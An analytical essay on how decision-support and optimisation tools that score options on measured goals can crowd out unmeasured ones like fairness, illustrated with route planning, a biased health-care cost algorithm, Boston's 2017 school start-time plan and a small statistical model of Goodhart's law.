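# How decision-support tools that optimise metrics can distort human judgement, and who is responsible

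## What decision-support tools do and where the risk lies

A decision-support tool is software that generates, scores, ranks or recommends options while a person keeps the final choice. Delivery firms use such tools to plan routes, hospitals to order waiting lists, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and governments to compare policies. The software can work through far more options than a person can, and it will usually find options that score better on whatever it measures. But most decisions also have to serve goals that nobody has turned into a number, such as fairness between workers, liberty, beauty or the political purpose of a programme. People can give those goals less weight when they use software that searches and ranks by what it can count.

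A manager at a parcel depot has to plan tomorrow's routes for six vans. By hand, the manager adjusts yesterday's plan until it looks good enough. With planning software, the manager loads the addresses and a minute later gets a ranked list of plans, each with its total distance and expected number of late deliveries. The manager may accept the top plan, choose another or change one. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) work through a similar case and distinguish two roles. The analyst models the problem and builds the tool. The decision-maker uses the tool, makes the final choice and, in theory, carries the responsibility. At the depot, the manager is the decision-maker, while the analyst may work for a software company and may never have met the drivers.

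In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems share the work of a task, here reaching a decision. Researchers often define it more narrowly. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective, and *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021) as coordination that benefits both sides. Both definitions assume a common aim that the depot may lack, because its manager and software share only part of the objective. The software minimises a formula, while the manager also wants a plan that the drivers can live with.

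The software's influence also depends on the depot where it is used. A sociotechnical system is a tool together with the people, rules, incentives and organisation in which someone uses it. Research on such systems goes back at least to Trist and Bamforth's work of 1951. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes the central idea of this research as being that the results of work depend on how an organisation arranges both its social and its technical side. It adds that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and company rules. If the firm pays the manager a bonus for low cost per parcel and demands a written reason for any departure from the top plan, the software will probably influence the manager much more than it would if the firm did neither.

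### Three jobs inside one decision

Making a decision involves framing the question, generating options and choosing one. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, took a version of this split from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems in organisations. Simon called the phases intelligence (finding a situation that calls for a decision), design (inventing and analysing courses of action) and choice. Bellenguez and colleagues use a similar split, with a "moderator" that turns a vague complaint about the delivery round into a definite question, a "generator" that produces workable answers, and a "decider" that picks one.

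The routing software generates nearly all of the plans. The manager formally chooses among them, but the software does much of the choosing too, because it discards thousands of plans before the manager sees any and ranks the rest. The analyst, rather than the manager, did most of the framing months earlier, when deciding which data the software would accept, which plans it would rule out and what it would minimise.

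When one person does all three jobs, the jobs overlap. Simon stressed that work on the options often sends people back to look at the problem again, and Bellenguez and colleagues likewise observe that someone planning by hand who finds no satisfactory route may go back and change the question. While shuffling stops, the depot manager might notice that every workable plan sends the same driver to the tower blocks with broken lifts, and might start asking how to rotate the rounds. Automation discourages this rethinking, because reopening the scope of the problem on every run would use up the time the software saves. This is arguably the largest change the tool brings, and it is easy to miss because the manager still approves the plan every day.

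The tool can still be useful. Gorry and Morton distinguished decisions by how much of them a rule can capture. Reordering stock is fully structured when demand and delivery times are predictable. A rule detects the shortage and a formula computes the order, so nobody needs to deliberate. For decisions that rules can't capture, a computer can do little more than supply data and display it usefully. They expected interactive systems to help most with decisions in between, where some phases follow rules and others need judgement. Route planning is clearly one of these.

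### Measured goals, unmeasured goals and the Pareto front

A goal is measured if the tool represents it by a number it can compute, and unmeasured if it matters to the decision but has no number in the tool. Whether a goal is measured depends on the tool as well as the goal. Fairness between drivers is unmeasured at this depot, but an analyst could measure part of it by counting heavy stops per driver.

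Here are four plans for the same day, with invented figures.

| Plan | Total distance | Late deliveries | Who gets the tower blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 km | 12 | The newest driver |
| B | 430 km | 6 | The newest driver |
| C | 470 km | 3 | The newest driver |
| D | 440 km | 8 | All six drivers, in turn |

The software records the two middle columns but not the last, which the manager knows. One plan dominates another if it is no worse on any measured goal and better on at least one. Plan B dominates plan D because it is both shorter and more punctual. No plan dominates A, B or C, because each does worse on one measure in exchange for doing better on the other. Those three form the Pareto front, the set of options where no alternative improves one measured goal without worsening another.

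Many tools also combine the measured goals in an objective function, a formula whose value the tool is designed to maximise or minimise. If the analyst treats each late delivery as equivalent to ten extra kilometres, the totals are 520 for A, 490 for B, 500 for C and 520 for D, so B ranks first with the lowest total. A different weighting could put A or C first. No positive weights can put D first, because B is better on both measures.

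D may well still be the best plan. If the manager thinks that sharing out the tower blocks is worth ten kilometres and two late parcels, D is the one to pick, but a screen that lists only the Pareto front will never show it. Brill (1979) argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that when a model of public works or services omits something important, the best plan can lie in the region that the model classes as inferior. Adding more measured goals does not solve the problem, because the front still contains only the plans that are best on the goals included. Brill proposed using optimisation to generate alternatives that help people think. Later methods turned this idea into a procedure, including modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which searches for options that are nearly optimal but very different.

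### How the risk builds up

A missing number does no harm by itself, because the manager could look at plan B, remember the newest driver and ask for something else. The omission changes decisions only if several things happen in sequence, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. The analyst gives some goals a number and leaves others out. Case studies of how real formulas came about can show which goals go missing and why.
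2. Search becomes cheap, but only on the goals with numbers. Mathematical models and simulations test this link by turning up the search effort and tracking what happens to a goal outside the formula.
3. The display puts the numbers side by side, where anyone can compare them at a glance. Experimenters can give everyone the same facts and vary only which of them appear as figures.
4. The person gives the numbered goals more weight than before. The evidence here consists of choices: what judges, officials or designers decide with a tool and without it.
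5. Review thins out as the tool produces more, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation in place of one's own checking. Researchers can plant errors in the recommendations and count how many people catch them.
6. Habits form, and people come to see the job as the tool presents it. Only studies that follow the same users for a long time, or that take the tool away again, can settle this.

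We can infer little about the other links from a strong result on one. People who favour the option with the better figure in a ten-minute experiment might choose differently at a depot, where an angry driver can confront them the next morning. There is also a decent argument that fast search should help the unmeasured goals. A manager who gets the routes in a minute has the rest of the morning to talk to the drivers, and can choose the fairest of fifty plans whose total distances differ by only a few kilometres. Whether that happens depends on what the screen shows and how the firm uses the time saved, so we can't tell from theory alone.

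### A test for distortion

A tool distorts a person's judgement when the person, using it, chooses differently from how they would choose on reflection with the same facts. Without this comparison, critics could easily call any decision they dislike a distortion.

Comparing choices made with the same facts separates distortion from learning. Suppose the software reveals that two vans cross the same congested bridge every morning, which the manager had never noticed. The manager changes the routes and, on reflection, is glad of it. The tool changed the decision by supplying a fact, and it did not distort the manager's judgement. Now suppose the manager already knows who gets the tower blocks and cares about it, but takes plan B because 430 looks better than 440. If the same manager, with the same information and a quiet hour to think, would have taken D, the tool has distorted the choice.

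Distortion can occur even when every figure on the screen is correct, so it is a different problem from inaccuracy. If software sends vans into roadworks because its map is outdated, better data will fix the error. Greater accuracy might even make distortion worse, if it gives people more reason to rely on the figures.

"The same facts" has to include the plans the software computed and discarded. Otherwise a filter that hides every fair plan would pass the test, because the manager chose sensibly among the plans that remained.

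An experimenter can randomly assign people to see a fact as a number or in words. If the two groups choose differently, the format affected some people's choices, but the difference doesn't show which group made the mistake. For example, people may neglect distance when it is described in words, and seeing it as a number may correct that. The experimenter therefore also needs to show people the facts in both forms, give them time to think, and ask which choice they stand by.

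A more philosophical difficulty is that reflection may have no fixed result to compare with. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a paper on AI simulations for policy, argues that exploration is the most valuable thing a simulation can support, because the user's understanding of the problem changes along with the solution. Someone who explores in this way should end up choosing differently, and may end up with different goals. The test can accommodate this because it depends only on whether people endorse the choice once they have the facts and the time, whatever goals they started with. But if years with a tool have worn away a manager's concern for fairness, the manager will endorse plan B on reflection too, and the test will miss the change. To detect it, researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves, or with colleagues who never used the tool.

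### From operational research to AI simulations

The idea that a problem and its solution take shape together is much older than today's software. It came out of a dispute over operational research, the use of mathematical models to plan production, transport and other operations. These methods had served industry and the military well by the middle of the twentieth century, and in the 1960s American planners tried to apply them to social policy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that this was bound to fail. They called problems such as a chess puzzle or an equation "tame", because the goal is clear and so is whether it has been reached. They called problems such as siting a freeway or reforming a school curriculum "wicked", because these have no definitive statement, no point at which the planner knows the work is finished, and answers that are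 better or worse rather than true or false. In their example, a planner who traces poverty to poor schooling rather than ill health has already partly chosen an education policy as the solution.

Rittel and Webber applied this to optimisation. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance, and setting these up, they wrote, "is the wicked part of the problem". The search for the optimum starts only after someone has made the most important decisions. They also reported that some of their contemporaries regarded liberty and equity as luxuries, to be replaced by "cybernetically feasible" values.

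Planning parcel routes is a far tamer problem than reducing poverty, and these critics would have accepted much of what the depot software does. They also argued from planning experience, without experiments, and were concerned more with what models can represent than with how models affect the people who use them. People in those years often complained that officials ignored the models. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, from 1976, attributed the limited acceptance of formal optimisation to ill-defined problems and vague, multiple objectives.

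The opposite worry, that people would depend on machines too much, came from human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants and flight decks and observed that designers who try to remove the human operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including supervision. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no one can check its working in real time, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. The depot manager is in a similar position. Nobody is going to recompute six routes by hand, so the manager's useful remaining task is to ask whether the plan is acceptable on grounds the software lacks. The comparison is limited because plant operators wait for rare faults, while the manager chooses every day.

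Current AI tools extend both lines of work to much larger questions. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) report in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that policymakers now use simulations to explore interventions and forecast outcomes, some of them with language-model agents standing in for citizens. They warn that the outputs are hard to validate. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) summarise research showing that people who decide with AI help usually do better than people working alone, but that human-AI teams rarely outperform the better of the two working alone. Such comparisons need a score, so they leave out any goal that doesn't have one.

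The AI Economist, a system that Lavin and colleagues describe, shows that the search can now extend to tax policy. Simulated workers earn income, pay taxes and learn by trial and error how to do well for themselves, sometimes by avoiding tax. A simulated planner keeps adjusting the tax schedule to raise a score that trades off income equality against productivity. The system treats equality as a measured goal, though a 1970s critic might have listed it among the things no model captures, and users can substitute another social objective. However, the simulated economy is small and leaves out social considerations and most of how people deal with one another, so a tax schedule's effects on those don't change its score.

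## How goals become a formula, and what is left out

A computer can't look for a better delivery round until someone has defined "better" in numbers. The client makes a request, and the analyst then chooses measures, sets limits, finds data and decides how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. A goal can be lost at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to leave it out.

For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for work such as logistics, health care and defence. Clients' first descriptions of the problem were usually vague and sometimes contradictory, so the modellers had to work out what the client wanted through meetings, e-mails and site visits. An analyst in transportation said that "99% of the time" the customer found something missing from the model.

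It is partly reassuring that the customer catches the gap, but customers mostly catch what matters to them. A depot owner who reviews the draft routes will notice a van that leaves before the warehouse opens, and may not notice which drivers are assigned the tower blocks. One interviewee said the people with hands-on knowledge of a process could be hard to reach. The sample is small and includes people the researchers already knew, so we can't use it to estimate how often goals are left out.

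### The request and the measures

Bellenguez and colleagues discuss a route-planning case in which a trader plans a delivery round by hand. The trader tries to keep the distance down but can't explore every route, so the plan has some slack and the driver can adapt it a little. Software given the same goal is much better at cutting distance and time, but it also removes the seemingly unproductive minutes that people had been using to rest or consult one another. The trader never asked for less rest, but the request didn't mention rest at all, and people had time for it only because planning by hand was imperfect.

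The analyst then has to choose measures, usually total distance or total time, because those are standard for routing problems. Bellenguez and colleagues attribute this partly to the "law of the instrument", the tendency to rely on a familiar tool whether or not it suits the problem. Analysts rarely include where the driver wants to stop for lunch, although it clearly affects how good the route is for the driver.

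A lunch stop has an address and a time, so an analyst could add it in an afternoon, and its absence is a matter of habit. Fatigue and isolation are harder to quantify, and unfairness between drivers depends on how the drivers see it. Difficulty is only part of the reason these goals are left out, however. Bellenguez and colleagues cite a body of testimony and research on the social isolation of lorry drivers, which has grown with digital management systems, and observe that most route-planning software still gives managers no direct way to adjust for it. Their illustration draws on the literature rather than a field study, so it shows how these goals can be omitted, but not how much drivers lose.

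Russell Ackoff, one of the pioneers of operational research, described a case in which analysts worked out an optimal scheme for rewarding workers with money. The workers rejected it, which caused conflict, and a scheme that rewarded them with free time replaced it. The analysts had thought of rewards only as money, so their formula could compare only sums of money, and refining it would not have led them to the better scheme.

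### Limits and data

Some goals enter a model as limits rather than as things to improve. The depot's analyst might rule out any plan that gives one driver all the tower blocks. Clients supply many of these limits, but analysts sometimes remove them for technical reasons. One modeller interviewed by Lawless and colleagues couldn't solve the full problem in a reasonable time, and relied on an easier version with fewer limits to get workable solutions. If the depot's analyst removes the limit that protects drivers, the decision will look purely technical even though it affects how the work is shared.

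The available data can determine even earlier what the formula includes. Several interviewees said that they couldn't formulate the problem properly until they understood the data, and one recommended a "data-first" approach over a "model-first" one. This is sensible engineering, but it favours whatever the organisation already records. A delivery firm probably has a satellite log of every van but no record of how tired its drivers were. The first version of its model will then include distance but not fatigue, which would require a survey that nobody has budgeted for.

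### The formula in symbols

Let *x* stand for a delivery plan, f₁(*x*) for its total distance and f₂(*x*) for its number of late deliveries. The weighted-sum form asks the computer to

minimise F(*x*) = w₁f₁(*x*) + w₂f₂(*x*),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the exchange rate between the two measures. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, this is the rule that put plan B first at the depot.

The constraint form optimises one measure and puts a limit on the other:

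minimise f₁(*x*) subject to f₂(*x*) ≤ b.

If the manager tolerates at most eight late deliveries, then b = 8. Plans B, C and D qualify, and B again ranks first because it is the shortest of the three.

Let q(*x*) stand for how fairly a plan shares out the heavy work, on any scale the manager likes. Neither form contains q, which has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. Two plans with the same distance and the same number of late deliveries get the same score, even if one is fair and the other sends the newest driver to every tower block. A plan that is one kilometre shorter than another and equally punctual ranks higher, however unfair it is. The ranking would stay the same even if the manager came to care ten times as much about fairness.

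Leaving a goal out of the formula doesn't always harm it. Shorter routes may get drivers home earlier, in which case minimising distance also happens to reduce fatigue. The benefit lasts only as long as shorter routes are also less tiring, and that link may weaken because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people or machines optimise it.

The analyst can include fairness as a rule or as a weight. A rule that no driver may take all the tower blocks excludes every plan except D. D scores 520 against B's 490, so the rule adds the equivalent of 30 kilometres, and it would still apply if it added 300. With a weight on fairness, the software would choose a less fair plan once the difference was large enough. Whether fairness between drivers should be traded off at all is a moral question, but it can easily look like a modelling detail to the analyst.

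Most real models combine an objective with limits. Lawless and colleagues give a small example, in which a factory earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. If *c* and *b* are the numbers made per day, the model is to

maximise 200*c* + 70*b* subject to *c* + *b* ≤ 35, *c* ≤ 20 and *b* ≤ 30.

The answer is to make 20 colour printers and 15 black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050. One team then works at full capacity and the other at half. The calculation does not consider whether either team minds.

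In public services, a different person may set the weights from the one who makes the daily decisions. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, take the example of an employment service, where an algorithm recommends which job seekers should get training and a caseworker has the last word. Senior officials or politicians choose the algorithm A that gives the highest value of

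F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A).

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight reflects how much the officials care about that statistic. This is the same weighted sum as before, with social values added. A caseworker who doesn't know the officials' aims may undo them one decision at a time. F may also omit values that caseworkers know from experience, because it includes only those the officials think of.

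### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A proxy can do harm even when the data are plentiful and the predictions accurate. The best-documented case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the tool predicted each patient's future health-care costs. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need, since sick people cost more and the bills are already on file.

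But at the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral to the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Closing that gap would have raised Black patients' share of referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

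The tool didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The error was using cost as a measure of medical need. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with a combination of cost and health measures, the bias fell by 84%. This was an easier problem than the drivers' fatigue because the records already contained a better measure of medical need.

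### Boston's school buses and start times

In 2017 Boston's school district had a budget problem that looked ideal for optimisation. Boston Public Schools' *Transportation Challenge*, a public contest, put the transport bill at $110 million, or 11% of the district's budget. Schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve three schools in a morning, but too many opened at 8:30, so many buses made only one or two trips. The district asked entrants to improve the routes, then set a start time for every school to minimise the number of buses and the total driving time. It also wanted start times balanced equitably, and asked how entrants would account for schools' preferences.

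A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both parts. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the team's software assigned pupils to stops, joined stops into trips and joined trips into a day's work for each bus. It produced several sets of routes for each school and picked the combination that let the district reuse the most buses. The resulting plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 under manual planning. The district cautiously took 50 off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

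Start times were harder to optimise because computing the routes for every possible timetable would have taken far too long. The team used a formula to approximate transport costs instead. For any two schools at any two start times, they estimated how easily the same buses could serve both, then added up these estimates over all pairs of schools. The formula could also include goals besides saving money, and the final plan pursued several. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, lists later starts for teenagers, who need the sleep, earlier finishes for young children, priority for special education and a fairer spread of start times, as well as lower costs.

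The plan did very well on these measures. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, adds that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, the highest share for any of these groups was 39%, among white pupils. Education Week (2019) puts the expected saving at $20 million a year.

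The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017, and families learned their schools' new times the next evening. About 84% of schools would change. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school's day would end at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, and a father there expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which takes many children with serious medical needs, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. One mother asked whether anybody had considered exempting it.

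The complaint about after-school care shows how meeting a measured goal can raise costs that the formula leaves out. Moving young children's hours earlier [kept the district's bus spending down](#) but raised families' spending on childcare, which the formula did not measure.

GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported that officials said they needed the earlier start times to control transport costs, while parents said the burden would shift to them.

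Fairness had a similar problem, even though the plan included it. The district's own analysis found no racial or socioeconomic pattern in the changes to start times. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and other civil-rights groups still opposed the plan, because parents of colour were more often in low-wage jobs with fixed hours and would find it harder to rearrange their days or pay for care. Both can be right, since the district had analysed who would get a good start time without measuring how well families could cope with a new one.

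The survey data could not have settled this. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the School Committee, respondents rated how they felt about each start time on a scale from 1 to 7. A parent could record disliking 7:15, but not how much worse it would be to move there from 9:30 with a job arranged around the old hours. Bertsimas and colleagues also found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. Responses conflicted, even within single schools, and one parent quoted in the slides proposed taking preferences "largely off the table".

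On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded that the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes.

After Ito co-signed an op-ed criticising the city's process, the developers asked to meet him because they thought the public had heard only part of the story. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white. They had known from surveys that some families at every school would be unhappy, but hadn't expected so much anger. Ito says the developers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as school days ending at 1:30 p.m. The photograph suggests that the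 people who protest aren't always the people who lose most, but it doesn't resolve the NAACP's objections.

Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed just such a constraint when she said that no school should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. In symbols, for every school,

|new start time − old start time| ≤ 60 minutes.

An analyst could easily add a limit on change to the formula. But the old timetable was unequal, so the limit would have protected whoever already had the good times. Goodman accepts that more stability would have meant less equity.

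### Does writing a formula expose the trade-offs?

Defenders of optimisation can reasonably reply that people who decide without a formula also trade goals against one another, and do it where nobody can see. Boston's old school timetable is an example. Under a policy from 1990, schools were supposed to rotate through the three start times every five years, but the district never enforced it and most schools kept their slots. When Bertsimas and colleagues studied the timetable, elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time, and no one had ever had to defend this arrangement as a choice. The researchers also warn that when a district changes times school by school, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most.

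The modelling also revealed connections that few people had noticed. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reported that hardly any parents had realised that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for younger children. The developers could also draw a curve showing how many extra buses each gain in parents' satisfaction would require.

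But while the decision was still open, only officials and developers could see most of this. Ito acknowledges that parents didn't know all the factors that went into the plan. The Globe published a simulation that let readers vary cost, preferences and pupils' health and see the results, but only after the plan had been dropped. The formula could also reveal only the trade-offs between goals that were in it. A plain list of start times revealed the disruption to families, because parents could compare it with their own mornings.

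I think the reply survives in a narrower form.

Writing the formula down made the omission easier to repair, although it didn't reveal it. Once the omission was known, Wu could state the missing rule in a sentence, and an analyst could have run the model again. Nobody could have done that with a timetable that had developed out of habit.

It is less clear whether the tool distorted the officials' judgement. They reversed the decision within about two weeks, which might suggest that they would have chosen differently on reflection. But they were under heavy political pressure by then, and they had learned more about families' lives. Not having known these things would explain their first decision even if the tool hadn't distorted their judgement.

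Two of the developers later tried again in San Francisco. Arthur Delarue told UVA Darden that the lesson from Boston was to let the people who know a school district explore what is possible, using schedules that are "good enough" rather than the best. The San Francisco district adopted new times in 2021, and a survey a year later suggested that most elementary-school parents and staff approved. But San Francisco had a much easier start than Boston, because a new state law had forced the district to act and its pupils were learning from home when it chose the times.

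## Why faster search can make the loss larger

Planning by hand accidentally leaves room for goals outside the formula, as with the trader's delivery round, and efficient software removes that room. Software that compares ten thousand plans gets much closer to the minimum distance than a depot manager who sketches ten and keeps the shortest. Part of the saving comes from cutting waste, but once that waste has gone, further savings tend to come from giving up the spare minutes and the fair shares.

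Bellenguez and colleagues warn that the better the algorithm performs on its own criterion, the greater the risk that it will remove this time. They add that firms don't always notice the resulting strain quickly and can't always correct it.

This explains how the loss can happen, but not when it outweighs the gain. Shorter routes save fuel and wages, and a depot might reasonably accept a little unfairness in exchange. A small model, with simple assumptions and invented numbers, helps illustrate when that exchange is worthwhile.

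### A model of choosing by score

Suppose that every plan has a measured score M for how short it is and an unmeasured score Q for how fairly it shares the heavy work, with higher scores better on both. Each score follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation better than the average plan. The correlation between the two scores is ρ, which is negative if shorter plans tend to be less fair. The true value of a plan is

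V = M + wQ,

where w is the number of standard deviations of distance that the manager would, on reflection, give up for one standard deviation of fairness.

The software draws n plans at random and the manager accepts the one with the highest M. Among plans with a given M, fairness averages ρM, so true value averages (1 + wρ)M. If eₙ stands for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then

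expected V of the top plan = (1 + wρ)eₙ.

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed the second figure numerically in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*. Because the expected maximum keeps rising with n, though more and more slowly, more search lowers the true value of the chosen plan only when wρ is below −1.

If one standard deviation of distance is 20 km and ρ is −0.5, every 20 km saved reduces fairness by half a standard deviation on average. A manager with w = 1 would accept 20 km of extra driving for a full standard deviation of fairness, so the loss is equivalent to 10 km and the shorter plan is still better. A manager with w = 3 would accept 60 km, so the same loss is equivalent to 30 km, which is more than the 20 km saved.

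As the search grows from 10 plans to 10,000, the expected true value of the top plan rises from 0.77 to 1.93 for the first manager and falls from −0.77 to −1.93 for the second. A randomly chosen plan has an expected value of 0, so the second manager would do better choosing at random. Fairness falls from −0.77 to −1.93 for both managers. Their results differ only because the shorter distance makes up for the lost fairness for the first manager but not for the second.

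The first manager still loses something. Someone who judged the same n plans by their true value would expect to get

√(1 + w² + 2wρ) × eₙ,

since the square root is the standard deviation of V. With w = 1 this comes to 1.54 for 10 plans and 3.85 for 10,000, so the top-scoring plan falls short by 0.77 in the small search and by 1.93 in the large one. The shortfall grows with n for any positive w, unless the two scores are perfectly correlated. The test for distortion counts the discarded plans among the facts, so this shortfall is the relevant loss when a manager simply accepts the top plan. Faster search can make the manager better off than before and still widen the gap between the plan the manager takes and the plan the manager would have wanted.

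The result depends heavily on the sign of ρ, which is open to argument. For rest, ρ is positive if shorter routes get drivers home earlier. But ρ also depends on which plans are in the pool. Among poor plans, the long ones are often tiring too. Once the analyst has ruled out the poor plans, the rest are more likely to gain on one goal by giving up some of another, so ρ may well turn negative as the software improves.

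### Filtering before a careful choice

A more sensible arrangement than blindly taking the top plan is for the software to produce a shortlist and the manager to choose from it by true value. If the software shortlists the 100 best-scoring plans out of 10,000, their average score is about 2.67. With w = 3, their average true value is therefore 1.33 below that of all the plans. But fairness still varies a great deal among the hundred, so a careful choice adds about 6.5, which gives a plan about 5.2 above the overall average.

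Here are the expected true values for several ways of choosing, all with ρ = −0.5.

| How the manager chooses | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score among 10 plans | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| Top score among 10,000 plans | 1.93 | −1.93 |
| Careful choice among 10 random plans | 1.54 | 4.07 |
| Careful choice among the 10 best-scoring of 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Careful choice among 100 random plans | 2.5 | 6.6 |
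| Careful choice among the 100 best-scoring of 10,000 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The shortlist of 100 beats a careful choice among ten random plans for both managers, which counts in the software's favour. But judging 100 plans takes ten times the effort of judging ten. If the managers have time to judge only ten plans carefully, the filter helps the first manager and harms the second (w = 3), who gets 2.3 from the software's shortlist and 4.07 from ten random plans.

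This result undermines the common reassurance that a person still makes the final choice. The filter does damage even though the manager in the model has perfect judgement, because the fairest plans rarely reach the shortlist. MGA, which deliberately generates varied plans, is partly a response to this problem.

However, the harm requires a strong preference for fairness. At ρ = −0.5, filtering becomes worse than chance only if fairness counts more than twice as much as distance, and many depots would not weight it that heavily. If the two count equally (w = 1), even accepting the top-scoring plan without review becomes better than choosing carefully among ten plans once the software has searched somewhere between 500 and 600 plans.

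### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The depot model is a special case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

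*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures the law covers into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a better player than average, but probably not the best available. The depot model fits this case because M differs from V by a fixed term, and their relation stays the same however long the search runs.

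Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Among plans drawn up by hand, a shorter route may well mean an easier day, but the shortest of ten thousand routes may be that short because it removes every pause. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) works through a stylised case in which a fitted model is highly accurate overall, yet the option it ranks first delivers none of the gain it predicts. Optimisation has moved the decision to the region where the model is wrong, which a check of average accuracy would barely test.

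Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers without making them better. At the depot, light traffic might make rounds both calm and punctual. If the firm improves its punctuality figures by promising later delivery times, the rounds stay as hectic as before.

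The adversarial form arises only when other people have their own aims. If a bonus depends on keeping late deliveries low, a driver may scan a parcel as delivered before reaching the door. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that using an indicator for social decisions gives people a reason to corrupt it.

Faster search alone can produce the regressional and extremal failures. The other two also require someone to act on the measure, so their severity depends more on bonuses and management than on computing power.

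The severity of the regressional form depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. When the error is normal, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly among the top-scoring options. When large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, the correlation can turn negative, and pushing the measure further then damages the goal. They derive a rough limit from this second case. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selection shouldn't be narrower than the top 49% of options, and safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Software that picks one plan in 10,000 is a hundred times more selective than taking the top 1%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a similar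 pattern across several distributions and finds that optimisation stays useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error.

Search can do harm even when every distribution in the model is normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) comes closest to the depot model, because it lets a normal error depend on the goal. In the depot's terms, its formula gives the true value at high scores as (1 + wρ) times the score. The paper calls the normal case benign because the goal keeps rising with the measure, but it assumes that the goal varies more than the error. With w = 3, the variance of V is 7 and the variance of the error is 9, so the assumption fails and search does harm.

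### The optimizer's curse

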